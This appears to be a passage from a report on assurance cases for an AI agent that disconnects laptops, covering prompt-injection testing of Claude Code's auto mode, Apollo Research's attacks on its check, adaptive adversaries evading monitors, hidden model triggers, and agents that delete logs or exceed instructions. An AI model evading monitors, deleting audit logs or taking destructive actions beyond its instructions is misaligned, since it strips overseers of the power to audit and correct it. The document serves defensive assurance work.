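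5. The company can reverse the agent's actions. Some mistakes become visible only after the agent has acted.
6. Somebody monitors the agent and can revoke its authority. Tests before deployment cannot cover what opponents do later.
7. Evidence expires after a material change. A test of the old system may not hold for the new one.
8. Somebody independent assesses the case. The people who built the agent may overlook its faults.

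### Claims and the tests behind them

The claim that "the agent is secure" is too broad to test. The company could test the narrower claim that, for the next 90 days on the office network, an outsider who can write text into alerts but cannot alter the network controls will be unable to make the agent disconnect a server. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, from the US Department of Defense, similarly limits its main claim to a system "operating within its defined scope". It also asks that the system's risks be acceptable, since no system is free of risk.

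A claim about the whole system helps because specialists tend to test only their own part. In the framework's example, penetration testers look for familiar software flaws and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot without testing whether a manipulated image can make it move dangerously.

The value of a test in which no attack succeeds depends on how the testers attacked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, of a feature in Anthropic's programming agent that uses an automated check, instead of a person, to approve or block risky actions. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the feature on.

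However, the testers had optimised their attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the newer ones. If the ten attempts at each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the 720 attempts are also closer to 72 independent tests. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 4 per cent on the success rate, instead of 0.4 per cent. Either limit applies only to attackers who do not adapt.

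A useful test report would include the testers' skill, what they could see of the defence, how many hours and attempts they used, and when they found each successful attack. If they were still finding new attacks on the last day, the company should expect an intruder to find more.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

The company cannot rely on the agent to notice when conditions have changed. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, concludes that AI models cannot reliably detect inputs unlike their training data. A conventional program could detect some changes by counting alerts with field names that never appeared in the tests. If these exceeded 1 per cent of all alerts, the program would stop the agent from disconnecting anything and let it only make recommendations.

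The National Academies also note that nobody can test every hidden trigger an attacker might have planted in a model. They recommend a separate monitor that checks performance while the system runs, and they want testers to deliberately make the model fail to see whether the monitor reacts. The company could do this by renaming log fields on a copy of its network. A monitor tested this way will catch accidental changes more reliably than deliberate ones, because an intruder can write a misleading alert that uses only familiar fields.

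### Small authority and reversible actions

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five other cyber agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance's main theme is limiting the authority of AI agents. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

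One example is a purchasing agent with access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An intruder who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses gains all of that access and can change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Giving the agent separate, temporary permission for each job would give the intruder much less access.

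An agent also has more authority if it can repeat an action. The company could tolerate one mistaken laptop disconnection but not 5,000, so it has to limit the total as well as the individual action. It also has to consider which laptops the agent could disconnect, because losing twenty at random would be an inconvenience, while losing twenty that belong to the security team could help an intruder a great deal.

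Reversing an action does not always reverse its effects. Reconnecting a laptop restores its network access, but its user may already have missed a deadline. The reversal also has to work without the agent, since an intruder may be controlling it.

Some actions cannot be reversed. In another example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an insider asks a maintenance agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, and keeping agents in an environment where they cannot write to the logs.

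### Monitoring with the power to revoke

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a finished assessment cannot bound what an opponent does afterwards. The company therefore has to keep watching the agent after approving it and be able to withdraw approval.

Singh tested this remedy on simulated tasks against an adversary that knew the monitor's rule and could see its current score. Over 24 task opportunities, the average number of security violations fell from 12.00 without monitoring to 3.81 with it. The monitor revoked the agent's authority in 45 of 48 deployments, so the agent carried out an average of 12.21 tasks instead of 24.00.

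Stopping early explains much of the improvement. Without monitoring, there was one violation for every two tasks, so 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations at that rate. The actual figure was lower, so the adversary apparently also caused fewer violations while the agent was still working. The monitor raised no alarms in 48 deployments without an attack, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6 per cent.

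A simple version of such a monitor keeps a score that compares two explanations of the agent's record. Suppose the company accepts mistakes in 2 per cent of disconnections and wants to know whether the rate has risen to 10 per cent. The score starts at 1. A mistake is five times as likely at the higher rate, so each one multiplies the score by 5. Each correct disconnection multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92.

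The company revokes the agent's authority when the score reaches 20. Three mistakes in the first 24 disconnections would be enough. If the chance of a mistake stays at or below 2 per cent, the chance that the score will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks it.

An opponent who causes mistakes in 4 per cent of disconnections would more likely than not escape this single-rate monitor for ever, because correct disconnections lower the score faster than mistakes raise it. Singh's monitor therefore averages the scores for many possible rates. The number of violations above the accepted rate can then grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of tasks, whatever the opponent does. In one calculation for 100 simulated robot tasks, the best possible attack caused 13.73 excess violations under Singh's monitor and 35.22 under one that used a single rate.

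A long clean record lets an opponent cause more mistakes before the simple monitor raises an alarm. After 100 correct disconnections, it would take eight mistakes in a row for the monitor's score to reach 20. The company could restart the score each month, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. If that chance is limited to 5 per cent a month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could be as high as 46 per cent.

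The monitor also needs information about which actions were mistakes, but intrusions the agent dismisses are often never discovered. The company could plant harmless test intrusions and count how many the agent misses, although real intruders may behave differently.

Singh's guarantee does not cover irreversible harm before the alarm, so monitoring works best for actions that the company can undo. The company also needs analysts or simpler tools to take over after revocation. Otherwise, an intruder could provoke a few obvious mistakes to get the agent switched off.

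### When evidence expires and who checks it

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* makes any declaration of assurance depend on continued work to maintain it, including new checks at regular intervals or after particular events. The company would have to decide in advance which events count. These should include any new model, prompt, tool, permission or log format, and any newly discovered attack.

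If the company records what each piece of evidence depends on, it has to repeat the tests of the agent's judgment when the model changes, but it can keep its test results for the network controls. This is a practical advantage of relying on controls, because suppliers replace language models much more often than companies replace the software that enforces a limit.

Even an improvement can cause new failures. Apollo Research, a UK company that studies AI safety, spent two weeks attacking the automated check in Anthropic's programming agent. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, then tested the revised check on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

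Apollo's second set of attacks also shows one benefit of outside assessors, since a developer cannot tune a system to tests it has not seen. But an outside assessor whom the supplier chooses, pays and can forbid from publishing is less free to report a failure than one who answers to the company buying the agent.

### A short assurance case

Suppose the company lets its alert-reading agent disconnect laptops, up to 20 in any hour, but not servers. Each laptop reconnects automatically after 30 minutes unless an analyst keeps it offline. The company wants to claim that, for 90 days on its office network, the agent will do more good than harm and cannot cause serious disruption, even if an intruder writes every alert it reads.

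| Claim | What it rests on | Evidence | Remaining deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot disconnect a server | Network controls that accept only machines on a list of laptops | Engineers try to disconnect every server by every available route, and the controls refuse | A laptop on the list may be doing a server's job |
| It disconnects at most 20 laptops in any hour | A limit in the same controls | Engineers send 10,000 commands in a burst, including some just before and after the hour | An intruder can use up the allowance |
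| Each laptop reconnects after 30 minutes | A timer separate from the agent | Engineers switch the agent off after a disconnection and check that the laptop returns | An infected laptop also returns if no analyst responds |
| Somebody will revoke the agent's authority if it misbehaves | The monitor and the duty manager | Unannounced drills with false disconnections | The monitor does not see missed intrusions |
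| Most disconnections are justified | The model | A month of recommendations without authority, and adaptive tests | Drift, new attacks and model updates |
| The agent catches most infected laptops | The model | Intrusions that testers plant on spare laptops | Real intruders may behave differently |

The first four claims depend on the limits and people around the model, which cap the damage from disconnections. At most 20 laptops can be offline at once on the agent's decision alone, and the company can lose at most 10 laptop-hours of work in any hour. If each laptop-hour is worth £50, an intruder with complete control of the agent could cost the company up to £500 an hour until somebody revoked the agent's authority.

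The limit on disconnections has to cover any period of 60 minutes. If the controls counted by clock hour, the agent could cut off 20 laptops at 9:59 and another 20 at 10:00. The company's list of 4,000 laptops may also include some that do a server's job. If the company inspects 300 of them and finds none, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about 40 on the whole list, at 95% confidence. It would be safer to search the network for laptops that other machines depend on and remove those from the list.

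The last two claims rest on the model, and the evidence for them is weaker, but the decision does not require them to be very accurate. Suppose a justified disconnection saves £5,000 on average and a mistaken one costs £25, for half an hour of lost work. The agent then saves more than it costs if more than one disconnection in 201 is justified. If analysts agreed with 180 of its 200 recommendations during the trial month, its accuracy could fall a long way before the company lost money.

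That calculation assumes somebody responds to a justified disconnection within 30 minutes. At night, the agent might interrupt an intruder for only half an hour. An intruder could also provoke 20 false disconnections and then work from another laptop for the rest of the hour.

The company could reasonably grant the authority for 90 days, provided that an analyst is always available and that, whenever the model changes, the agent returns to making recommendations until testers have repeated the relevant tests. The company should not reduce its other defences or treat a lack of alerts from the agent as an all-clear. The case gives much stronger support to the claim that the agent's mistakes will do little harm than to the claim that it will stop a capable intruder.

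### Whether human approval is a formality

The company might want more protection for servers and require an analyst to approve each disconnection the agent requests. Whether this helps depends on how carefully analysts read the requests. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of its programming agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate is not itself evidence of carelessness.

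The company's experiment is more informative. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89.0 per cent of the same commands. It allowed only six that the testers had refused, so in this setting, also requiring the testers' approval would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6 per cent.

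The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was comparing them with its own product. An analyst who receives one request a week to disconnect a server might do much better. Users of the programming agent reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections presumably have nothing to do with safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to rarer, more meaningful requests.

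Replacing the analyst with a second model would eliminate fatigue but create other problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the automated check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

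The company can make approval more useful by showing the analyst the original evidence. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated check so that they cannot lead the check to a bad decision, and the same precaution could help an analyst. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

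Approval also needs testing like any other control. The company could plant false requests and count how many the analysts refuse. If they refused all ten, the true rate of wrongful approval could still be as high as 26 per cent, so the company would have to keep testing for some time.

### Paperwork, misleading numbers and delay

A company can fill in a table of claims without learning anything about its agent. The best-known example of this kind of failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. After one caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the safety case had missed the main dangers and was essentially "a 'paperwork' exercise". He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

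Hawkins (2025) writes in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that people who begin a safety case by assuming the system is safe look mainly for evidence that supports that assumption. If they write the case after the system is finished, they also can no longer influence its design. Hawkins proposes stopping after each step of the argument to look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt it.

An independent reviewer then examines the case, and the company updates it when the system changes. Hawkins illustrates the method with an infusion pump. The example shows how to use the method but does not establish that the method leads to better decisions.

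Before testing starts, the company can also write down which results would make it refuse to give the agent authority. If nobody can think of any, the assessment will not influence the decision.

Giving a number for overall confidence in an assurance case may make a weak case look stronger than it is. Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve methods for calculating such numbers in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), written for NASA. They found that nine of the twelve could give implausible results, and only two came with any empirical assessment. They concluded that these methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

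A weighted average can hide low confidence in an important claim. Suppose the company gives ten claims equal weight and has 95 per cent confidence in nine of them, but only 10 per cent confidence in the tenth, that the controls protect servers. The average is 86.5 per cent, although the company has good reason to think the most important control does not work. Rushby's formula for the probability of failure does not average claims this way, but it requires a value for *c*, the confidence that the system has no relevant faults. Graydon and Holloway give little reason to think anyone can calculate that value reliably from an assurance argument.

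Measured numbers are less open to this criticism. The company can check how many laptops the agent can disconnect in an hour and what share of planted intrusions it misses. It is safer to report such figures separately, so that the person who accepts the risk can see the weakest one.

Another objection is that careful assessment takes too long when attackers already use AI. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* accepts that the US military must adopt AI faster than it has before. It argues that clear requirements should save time, because developers will know what evidence they need and can reuse existing safety and security tests. That is plausible, though a framework can also add another layer of approval.

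The time needed should depend on how much authority the agent would have. The company can start using the agent for recommendations almost immediately, and gather evidence from that use while engineers test the limits on disconnections. If the model is later replaced, only the claims that depend on it need new tests.

The objection may be correct for wider authority, because a supplier may replace the model faster than testers can examine it. The company would then have to keep an older model, accept a weaker claim or withhold the authority. It could also decide in advance to widen the agent's authority for a few hours during a severe attack, when doing nothing would be unusually harmful.

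### What official schemes require

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners comes closest to the eight requirements. It covers limited authority, reversible actions, monitoring, automatic restriction of an agent's permissions, and regular outside reviews of systems with high privileges. In a July 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also calls for kill switches and ways to restore the last known safe state.

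The joint guidance is advisory, so organisations can ignore it. It recommends adversarial testing, but not that testers state how much effort they put in or limit their claims to a particular opponent and duration. It also sets no rule for when evidence expires.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare accuracy levels and, where appropriate, address attacks such as data poisoning. The article does not cover how much effort testers put in, limits on a system's authority, the reversal of individual actions or the power to revoke that authority. Other articles cover human oversight and, as Singh notes, monitoring after a system goes on the market. Many providers may assess their own systems.

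These duties would probably not apply to the company's agent anyway. The Act treats some safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. A tool that can disconnect machines could therefore face fewer requirements under the Act than one that helps an employer choose between job applicants.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls for monitoring after deployment. In 2025, NIST proposed adapting its existing catalogue of security controls to AI agents, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. That catalogue already covers access limits, continuous monitoring and independent assessors. In the proposal, NIST did not ask for a claim about how an agent will behave against a named kind of opponent, or for a statement of how hard testers tried to mislead the agent.

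DARPA's SABER programme deals almost exclusively with adaptive testing. It aims to build and equip a red team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions. SABER is a research programme, not a condition of approval, so it does not cover the limits on authority, reversal, revocation and expiry. Its results could still help, because the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners depends on tests that barely exist. The agencies warn that gaps in current methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible", and advise organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until those methods improve.
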